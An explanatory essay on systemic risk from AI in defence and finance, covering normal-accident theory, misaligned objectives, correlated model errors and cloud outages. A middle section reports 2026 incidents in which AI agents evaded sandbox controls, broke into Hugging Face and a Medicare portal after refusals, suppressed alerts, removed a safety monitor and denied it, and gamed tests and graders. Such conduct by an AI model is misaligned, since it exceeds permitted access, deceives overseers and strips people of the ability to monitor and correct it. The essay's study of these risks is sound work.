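# Systemic risk from autonomous defence systems and economic AI

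## What systemic risk is and where these AI systems are used

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads or repeats until a whole system stops working. If the software that settles a country's card payments fails, for example, shops cannot sell, wages arrive late, and firms that did nothing wrong run short of cash. A car model with bad brakes endangers people in and near those cars, but its maker can recall it while other traffic keeps moving. Economists developed the idea of systemic risk for banking, and the financial crisis of 2008 made it widely known. Researchers and regulators now also apply it to artificial intelligence, because AI prepares or makes decisions in banks, companies and armed forces.

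A systemic failure could do the most harm in defence and the economy. In defence, the fear is unintended escalation, where a conflict grows more violent although no government chose that result. In the economy, AI might destabilise markets within minutes, or hollow out an industry over some years, meaning that the industry loses jobs, firms and skills faster than its workers, suppliers and region can adjust.

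In a common-cause failure, many parts fail together because they share a component, model, supplier or source of information. Contagion is failure passing from one part to another through a link between them, such as a debt or a data feed. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one causes or worsens the next. Scholars differ on whether systemic risk requires such a chain. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects definitions of both kinds. Kaufman and Scott's requires only that an entire system break down, while Schwarcz's requires an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. A bad software update that stops every bank at once fits Kaufman and Scott's definition but fits Schwarcz's poorly, because no bank brought down another. The broader definition suits AI better because one model can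 serve thousands of firms that have no dealings with each other.

Hacker and colleagues name four marks of a systemic harm: its scale, a collective damage larger than the sum of individual losses, the chance that it is irreversible, and a complexity that makes its spread hard to predict. They also sort AI's systemic risks by where the AI is used. At the single-model level, one widely adopted model makes the same error in hiring, lending and content moderation at once, which is close to common-cause failure. At the multi-model level, separate models fail together, for instance when institutions train them on similar data and they all sell at the same time. The remaining levels cover AI inside large online platforms, where recommendation software can amplify harmful material, and AI inside institutions such as police forces, courts and banks. This scheme shows where a risk arises but doesn't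 explain how the damage spreads, and an older theory is more useful for that.

### Why some accidents are hard to prevent

The American sociologist Charles Perrow based his theory of accidents on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), four things failed there. Three had failed before, the fourth was a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by responding as they had learned to. More than half the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

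Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see, through feedback loops, shared connections or instruments that measure things only indirectly. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow immediately and in a fixed order, with little spare time, staff or equipment to absorb a mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it breaks people can understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can retract a bad decision. When a system has both properties, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow called the result a "normal accident", which may be very rare but follows from how the system is built. *Accidents,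 Normal* lists weapon systems and banking among the fields the theory covers, and Perrow's chart of risky systems includes military early warning.

In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima because he blamed both on management failures. He also excluded the 2008 financial crisis because it followed years of ignored warnings, although he thought tight coupling had let its failures cascade. An AI failure could likewise spread even if its cause is easy to understand.

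Some safety engineers think Perrow gave up too early. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity and can itself cause accidents. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its couplings. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers split the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. Designers can also limit the harm from accidents they can't predict, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks. Perrow partly agreed, since he recommended building systems from modules that keep failures from spreading. The remaining dispute is over whether owners will accept looser designs, which are usually slower or less efficient.

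It is harder to say who should be in charge of a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires fast decisions by people at the centre who can see the whole system, but complex interactions require judgement by the people nearest the fault. Perrow found no clear way to have both without massive redesign.

In 2018, the governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued for extending Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI, an argument that appears in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). He describes AI systems as complex, opaque and fast, and their developers as facing competition and having goals other than safety. This is plausible as a general description, but it does not establish that a given trading system or missile battery will suffer a normal accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular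 deployment has to specify which parts interact and how.

### Wrong goals, weak guards and sound systems that clash

AI can go wrong in different ways. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its operators or the public want. Such a system can work exactly as programmed, as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. A poorly guarded system has permission controls, security, testing or supervision too weak for what it can do, whatever its goal. Several systems can also do harm together, even if each has a reasonable goal and decent safeguards. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) stress that good behaviour in every component does not guarantee good behaviour in the whole.

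A hypothetical example shows how these problems differ. Suppose a supermarket chain hands its ordering to an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions on its own, such as trading, buying or running programs. If managers score the agent only on cost, it may drop every supplier except the cheapest and leave the shops without reserves. That would be hyper-optimised economic AI, which pursues one narrow business measure, such as cost or profit, so hard that it harms things the measure leaves out. If the goal is sensible but the agent pays any invoice it receives, a fraudster can empty the account. Better permissions would prevent the fraud, but they would not prevent a shortage if ten rival chains had well-made agents that all read the same storm forecast and ordered bottled water in the same minute. The wholesalers would run out, yet an auditor who examined any one of the agents would find nothing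 to correct.

In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank had told Parliament in April that it was running simulations and scenario exercises and would look for "herding" among trading agents, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported. These warnings and tests are not evidence that AI agents have already disrupted a market.

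Grey and Segerie use "systemic risk" only for harms that emerge from the way AI fits into society and that don't require any single system to behave badly. A wider definition is useful because a large breakdown can also begin with a misaligned or poorly guarded system, and Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to have several causes. Darius and colleagues distinguish sudden harms, such as a blackout in an AI-run power grid, from slow erosion, such as political polarisation linked to social media. A war or a market crash would be sudden like the blackout, while hollowing-out would be gradual.

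### What armed forces use

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Militaries automated air and missile defence early because a ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile. The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot have long had modes in which a computer detects, ranks and fires at incoming objects while people watch and can intervene. Much of that software follows fixed rules and does not use recent AI, but it already works faster than a person could approve each shot.

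Drones vary much more. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at radar transmitters it detects by itself. In Ukraine, a pilot commonly picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study group report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the war there as the most visible example of fighting with AI and autonomous weapons. It lists drones that reorder their own targets as conditions change only as a possibility for future operations. Armed forces rarely disclose how often drones attack targets that no person chose, so it is uncertain how common this is in late 2026.

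The use of AI to recommend targets is better documented. A decision-support system is software that analyses a situation and recommends actions to a human who decides. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to recognise and classify targets in large volumes of surveillance data. The software company Palantir later took it over, and NATO uses the resulting Maven Smart System. Israel has used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, that draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for targeting. Ukraine used another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence for long-range strikes around Kherson. The Belfer Center sees possible benefits, including fewer misidentified targets and automatic warnings that pause an attack when civilians appear. It also warns that relying too heavily on such tools could lead to unintended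 engagements and leave diplomats too little time. A person still makes the decision in all these systems, but how much control that gives them depends on how much time they have and whether they can check the recommendation.

Military AI increasingly comes from the same companies as civilian AI. A large language model is an AI model trained on text. It answers questions and can plan and act through software. A Belfer Center report notes that leading developers of these models have dropped their earlier bans on military use. States that cannot afford to build such models can license them, which lowers the cost of entry but may also make armies, like banks, dependent on a few suppliers. The report includes an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

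### What businesses use

Finance has the best figures. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey of the subject, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Four in five firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents. How much those agents may do is another matter, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown:

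| What the agents may do | Share of full respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within rules set beforehand | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live supervision | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. The largest trading houses are also cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on the Financial Times.

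Of the 196 firms that took part, only 105 completed the full survey, so 2% means about two firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector, and that the rise in AI use from 75% of respondents in 2024 to 86% should be read with care because the respondents and the questions changed. The data is also self-reported. The percentages count firms, but ten respondents held 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the most important ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The survey therefore gives little idea of how many decisions, or how much money, agents handle. The 2% figure also doesn't cover all machine autonomy, since an agent that acts within preset rules may need nobody's approval when it acts.

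Firms have been less cautious about suppliers, although a supplier's failure can stop a bank's work even if people are in charge of every trade. Outside companies provided 53% of the systems that respondents rated highly important. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, and the top three providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of relationships in that category. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems they had bought, and that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving a cloud provider.

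Elsewhere, adoption figures depend heavily on the survey question. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 81% of surveyed financial firms were adopting AI at some level. In a global survey summarised in *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, only about 21% of firms had moved beyond the pilot stage with agents, far below the British 80%. Some of that gap surely comes from differences in what the surveys counted as deployment.

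Office productivity and coding agents were the most common types among the British firms. Coding agents matter for systemic risk because they change programs on which other systems run. Customer service agents are less common. DIGIT reports that 16% of full respondents have agents that handle customer communications, rising to 34% when planned deployments are included. Purchasing agents are newer still. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes payments that an agent starts for its user as an emerging use, and Legal 500 mentions several pilots among applications to the FCA's testing programmes. By October 2026, British regulators had issued a joint statement on personal agents that shop for people, which sets out duties but does not give the number of users.

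### From a fault to a breakdown

The FCA's *The Mills Review* argues that as AI moves from recommending to acting, risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. Such harm would develop in roughly three stages. First, a fault would arise in a system with the wrong goal or weak safeguards, or from the interaction of several systems that each work properly alone. It would then affect many users, either because they share the fault or because links between them pass it on. Finally, it would develop faster than people could respond, because machines act in seconds while people need time to notice the problem, agree on its cause and find someone with the authority to intervene.

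Stopping an automated system can cause harm because its work stops too. A circuit breaker, a rule that pauses activity automatically when a set limit is passed, can give people time to respond, and a kill switch can shut a system down at once, but neither takes over the system's work. An organisation also needs fallback capacity, which is the people, skills and equipment that can take over when the system stops. Without it, a bank that switches off a faulty payment system leaves its customers unpaid, and a ship that switches off its missile defence during an attack is undefended against the next missile.

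## How the first failure happens: wrong goals and weak guards

A single misaligned or poorly guarded AI system can start a breakdown that spreads. Researchers have studied wrong goals mostly with mathematics and simulated tasks. Real cases became much easier to find in 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions.

### Goals that leave something out

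An AI system usually pursues a score that stands in for what its owners want. A video site may want its users to be well informed and content, but clicks are much easier to count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine raises such a score as high as it can.

In the model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The machine's score counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so once the machine has used them all, more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a minimum level. The machine changes the world step by step and keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

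If this process settles, every omitted feature ends at its floor. If the machine stopped while an omitted feature was still above its floor, it could still raise its score by taking a little from that feature and spending the freed resources on something the score counts. It therefore could not have reached its best score. This does not require a hostile machine, because a feature that adds nothing to the score is useful to the machine only as a source of resources.

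Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with each feature at 5. A machine that maximises only revenue plus engagement will raise each of those to about 7.1 and let diversity and well-being fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. When the researchers traced the process over time, welfare rose at first, so an owner who looked only at the early results would have thought the system was working. Welfare then levelled off and fell, ending below its starting point whichever pair of features the score counted.

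Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that letting an omitted feature fall to its floor "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Every trade between features must eventually become a bad one, for instance because each extra click adds less to welfare while taking away more of something else. At least one omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Under those conditions, welfare can fall below any given level if the floor is low enough. Choosing better features to count or using a different optimisation method does not prevent this.

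The theorem assumes that the score never changes, that the machine never stops early and that it can move every feature. Real systems often break at least one of these assumptions. A stock-ordering program, for example, can empty a warehouse but can't lower the quality of local schools. Two remedies follow from the model. Designers could make the machine hold omitted features constant, but they would have to know what those features are. People could also revise the score as conditions change, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources or interfere with the revisions, and that it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. An automated trader or missile battery may act too fast for that.

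A score can also fail when it covers everything that matters but measures it badly. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that picking the highest scores remains useful if extreme scores come mostly from real quality. If they come mostly from measurement errors, harder optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. For example, a firm that buys from its top-rated supplier does well when a few suppliers are outstanding, and badly when a few have faked their ratings. Early success is a poor guide here too. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), scores track real quality well early in a model's training, but strong optimisation pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the scoring system can't judge reliably.

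### A warehouse with no spare stock

Suppose a wholesaler supplies hospitals with 100 cases of intravenous fluid a day and keeps 1,000 cases in reserve, enough for ten days. Storing a case costs 50p a day, so the reserve costs £182,500 a year. The wholesaler gives the ordering to an AI system and scores it only on the cost of buying, moving and storing the fluid. Each case removed from the reserve improves the score, and shortages don't affect it. The system therefore runs the reserve down to zero and sends each morning's delivery straight to the hospitals.

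Then a flood closes the factory for eight days. The old reserve would have covered the gap with 200 cases to spare, but now the hospitals are 800 cases short. If each missing case costs them £500 in cancelled operations and emergency purchases, they lose £400,000.

Cutting the reserve from ten days to eight was sensible, because it saved £36,500 a year and the hospitals would still have received every case during the flood. Cutting it from eight days to zero saved another £146,000 a year but caused the whole loss. The score improved with every cut, so it did not show where to stop. If such floods came only once in ten years, holding no reserve would be cheaper on average, but patients would still have operations cancelled when a flood came.

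After the flood, the wholesaler could require the system to keep eight days' stock at all times, but the system might then save money by dropping the only backup haulier. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that designers can usually fix a failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Its example is an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid then has fewer small outages but a much higher risk of an enormous one.

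Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will do worse than one that acts at random. A random agent is mostly useless, but it lacks the skill to do great damage. To make the capable agent safe, designers would have to specify a safe outcome and many alternatives, because any one outcome may be unattainable. The researchers suggest that designers of a coding agent could have to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each taking perhaps terabytes to describe.

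The proof's weak point is its assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. People know that a blackout in March is bad because they know that a blackout in February was bad, and an AI system can learn this too. The researchers also tried a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and expect the difficulty to remain. They add that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their scores have been harmless, and that limiting an agent's abilities can make even an imperfect goal useful.

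Experiments suggest that pressure to hit a target is enough to make some current models break rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 large language models on simulated tasks with strong performance targets. The models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0.0% to 62.8% of cases, and most did so in at least a quarter. Some later judged their own actions unethical. The range is encouraging because at least one model either met its targets within the constraints or gave up the targets, but a company that buys an agent may not know whether it will break constraints. Because the tasks were simulated, the percentages do not show how often agents break rules at work.

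### Weak guards

Excessive permissions, like those of the supermarket agent that paid any invoice, are the simplest kind of weak guard. In defence, software that should only recommend targets might have a live connection to the weapons, so a bad recommendation could become an attack before an officer sees it.

Untested updates can do more damage than a single bad decision because they change how a system makes all its decisions. In 2012, faulty software quickly harmed the American trading firm Knight Capital. A faulty update to an air-defence system might make it classify an airliner as a missile, or a missile as an airliner. Testing helps only if the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, when some of the company's staff used it, failed in ways that the tests before its release had missed.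 OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added closer monitoring before it restored limited access.

Corrupted data is harder to notice, because the software may run perfectly while using false information. A lender's system could approve thousands of bad loans because of forged income records. An enemy could feed an air-defence system false radar signals so that it fires interceptors at targets that do not exist, or tamper with its training images so that it fails to detect a certain kind of drone.

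An intruder who steals access to a system can do whatever the system can do. A thief who controls a company's purchasing agent can place orders that look genuine to suppliers, and an enemy inside a military network could read plans or switch off defences just before an attack. Narrow permissions limit the damage even when security fails. The defence examples are hypothetical, but in 2026 AI agents entered other organisations' computers without any outside criminal directing them.

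### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had relaxed some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had tried to cut the models off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find answers to the test. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and published some of it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The incident did not affect OpenAI's products or customer data.

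Both a wrong goal and weak guards contributed. The score rewarded correct answers, and some agents had earned high scores by cheating during training, which may have encouraged more cheating. Some of the test questions may have had no solution, yet the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they carried on for days because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it. Much of the intrusion therefore did nothing for their scores. The guards had failed earlier, when agents that OpenAI had set up to work separately found ways to communicate and shared what they discovered. Staff had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July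 did not grasp what it meant.

The Australian case did less damage but took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. The agency did not read the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had also missed the intrusion.

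The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests, but the agent kept trying until it found a way in.

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that on 3 October one agent suppressed security alerts because it applied an instruction about chat messages to them too. On 6 October another removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied it. Both were doing routine internal work. The immediate harm was a gap in OpenAI's own supervision, and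 the company did not class either case among its most severe.

OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for this behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company was considering whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might fix the first problem. The second would be much worse, because the agents would tend to evade any new monitor as well.

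Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most from May or June. In one, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked it, and the AI model grading its work did not consistently treat this as wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that such graders can make cheating more common, because an agent that cheats without being caught is still rewarded. In another case, an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports.

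### Why none of this became a cascade

None of these incidents set off a chain of failures in other organisations. They are good evidence that agents exceed their instructions and that their owners may find out late, but much weaker evidence that such a fault could bring down a market or start a war, because none of these agents was running a payment network or a weapon. The Medicare portal was separate from the main Medicare system, which limited how far the damage could spread. The Hugging Face intrusion came closer to a chain of failures, since agents shared discoveries and moved from one company's computers to another's, but the damage was still limited.

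The public record may also leave out worse cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collects 26 earlier incidents from company documents and private reports, but METR could not rule out much more severe ones that companies had kept private or never noticed. Before any cascade occurred, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the 2026 incidents reinforced its call for financial firms to prepare for cyber and operational risks from AI, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*.

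## Why many users of the same AI can fail together

Each of OpenAI's rogue agents did its damage in one or two organisations, but a fault in a shared model can affect many organisations without spreading between them. If a thousand lenders use the same model to judge loan applications and the model misreads a new kind of payslip, all thousand will make the same mistake at once. Cutting the links between lenders would stop contagion, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of common-cause failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls the AI version "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The term recalls farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest in a region that grows only one crop.

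The idea owes much to a 2021 proof by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, which Ross, So and colleagues (2026) recount in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. The proof shows that correlated errors can leave a society worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than the alternatives.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. A new screening tool wrongly rejects only 5%, so every employer gains by switching to it. But once all ten have switched, they reject the same 5% of good applicants, who then can't get a job with any of them.

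### The arithmetic of shared errors

A large group can be reliable even when its members make mistakes, because unrelated errors tend to cancel out. If one trader values a share too high and another too low, the average may be about right. The more closely related the errors are, the less they cancel out.

Suppose there are N systems. The variance of a system's error, written s², measures how widely the error scatters around its average. The correlation r measures how far two systems err together: it is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. If every system has variance s² and the average correlation between pairs is r, the variance of the group's average error is:

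(1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the N errors. That variance is made up of N individual variances of s² each and N(N − 1) covariances between different errors, which average r·s². Dividing the sum by N to get the average error divides the variance by N², which gives s²/N + (N − 1)r·s²/N. Rearranging this gives the formula.

Adding systems shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second term stays the same because it does not contain N. If the errors are unrelated, r is zero and so is the second term. Otherwise, the group's error cannot fall below the second term.

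Ross and colleagues estimated both quantities for a set of large language models that made trading decisions. A single model had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48. Putting those figures into the formula gives:

| Number of models | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if the errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
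| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.00021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.000021 |

Almost all the benefit of adding models comes from the first ten. The typical size of an error depends on the square root of the variance, so a hundred of these models, whose errors are correlated, would reduce it by only about 31%, compared with 90% for a hundred independent models. An unlimited number of them would be about as reliable as two independent models.

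### Better models, more similar behaviour

To get these figures, the researchers gave seven models 64 invented trading situations, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model responded five times to each situation, and the researchers averaged the responses. They then estimated how much of each model's trading the price gap could explain. Trading on that gap pushes the price towards the true value, so they set this part aside and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models.

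The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models. This held for two measures of capability, MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning) and Chatbot Arena (a ranking based on users' preferences). Neither involves trading. Having the same provider did not predict how similarly two models behaved. If these findings are right, a bank that buys a second strong model from a different company may get less protection than it expects.

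The evidence for the provider result is thin, however. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so whichever seven took part, only three of the 21 pairs can have come from the same company. The link with capability is also less certain than it would be with 21 separate measurements, because the pairs overlap, with each model appearing in six of them. But in a study that Ross and colleagues review, Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Ross and colleagues also review a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found roughly 60% agreement on wrong answers but attributed this to shared architectures. That suggests a model's origin does matter.

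The remainders also may not be errors. They include each model's response to analysts' views and recent price movements, and two good models might respond to the same facts in the same sensible way. The researchers accept this. The effect on the market depends on whether the shared response turns out to be right, so they tested one case in which it was and one in which it wasn't.

In a simulated market, AI agents traded a single share over 100 rounds alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 about two thirds of the way through. All the agents in a run were copies of the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even so, when the agents received broadly accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as they made up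 more of the market. This was true for all three models.

The researchers then had every agent read eight false comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. After the true value jumped to 120, an agent that believed the comments would have valued the share at 92 to 96 and sold at a price of 100, when it should have bought. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. When the commentary was mixed and harmless, all the agents' orders had pushed the price in the right direction. With the false commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

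This is good evidence that shared information can turn a stabilising group of agents into a destabilising one, but the test was severe. The comments were unanimous and constant, and they told the agents to trade on the lower value. The random traders read nothing, so the comments couldn't mislead them, and human traders given the same comments might have done badly too. The researchers ran each condition only five times with accurate information and three times with commentary. A real market also has many assets, and traders who would profit from spotting the mistake. Each run used one kind of model, so the simulation can't show whether a mixture of models from different companies would have failed the same way. The researchers also didn't vary the number of traders to test whether the floor appears in a market as the formula predicts.

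### When a shared service stops

Outside simulations, the clearest common-cause failures are outages, in which a service stops for many customers at once. Outages can be very large because so few companies supply the services. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had about 30% of the cloud computing market in late 2025 and Microsoft's Azure about 20%, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. The Bank of England's survey showed that British financial firms depend even more heavily on a few providers.

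Major outages also seem to be getting more common. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that one tracker counted 18 at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and the network company Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, compared with 44 in the previous six years combined.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks with no connection to each other failed within hours because they had all installed it. *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026) puts the insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

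AI services have failed in a similar way, though more briefly. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible update stopped one of OpenAI's internal services from retrieving user data. That one fault disrupted ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the platform that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models. Engineers withdrew the update after about 51 minutes, but a bug let an automated system install it again, causing another 34 minutes of errors (OpenAI, 2026).

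Two days earlier the same three services had failed when maintenance at an infrastructure supplier removed network routes that OpenAI depended on. After a first recovery, the supplier's automatic defences against malicious traffic caused a second wave of errors, and full recovery took 6 hours and 42 minutes. More often, OpenAI's own changes to its settings caused the failures. OpenAI traced a February outage of nearly three hours to one such change. Another overloaded part of its capacity for about 40 minutes on 14 July, and mismatched settings in its sign-in systems locked out some users for half an hour on 19 August.

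Google's London outage of 20 October 2026 is a particularly clear case because the backup controller failed for the same reason as the main one. The data centre normally had two electricity feeds, but engineers had disconnected one for repairs. At 6:53 am a cable fault cut the other. Diesel generators should have started while batteries kept the computers running for about five minutes. The main controller and its standby were both meant to start them, but they ran identical logic and read the same sensors. The sensors detected voltage on the far side of the disconnected feed, so both controllers registered a healthy supply and neither started the generators. When staff tried to switch the site to another source remotely, the controller blocked them because of the same false reading.

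The computers lost power at about 7:00. Google Cloud (2026) reports that electricity returned to the computer halls at 8:20, but engineers needed until 13:08 to restore almost all the virtual machines, partly because they had to protect data on storage devices that had shut down abruptly. Customers' work also moved to neighbouring data centres and overloaded them. Customers of the online bank Revolut couldn't pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that some customers of Lloyds and HSBC couldn't log in, and that the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales also failed.

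Microsoft had a longer and wider outage on 12 November. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, the company's email service. Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect: some servers were out of use, the Teams messaging service had moved its traffic to the same gateway, and North American demand was at its peak. As servers failed, their traffic moved to others with the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding.

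The Microsoft outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and reached more than 70 countries, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). British hospitals cancelled some operations, and some staff went back to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated total losses at about $7 billion. The tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft 365 also returned errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Organisations that ran Microsoft's software on their own servers had less trouble.

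These outages are strong evidence that one fault can stop thousands of organisations, but only indirect evidence that an AI model could mislead thousands at once, because none of them came from a model's bad judgement. A misleading model might be harder to handle than an outage. Users notice within minutes when email stops, but a model that still answers promptly could misjudge the same kind of case everywhere for weeks before anyone noticed. The supplier might then have to withdraw the model from all its users. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could itself disrupt many firms.

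### One good system or many poor ones

Large suppliers can afford better engineers and more testing than a small bank or a hospital can, so a single well-tested system may fail less often than many poor ones.

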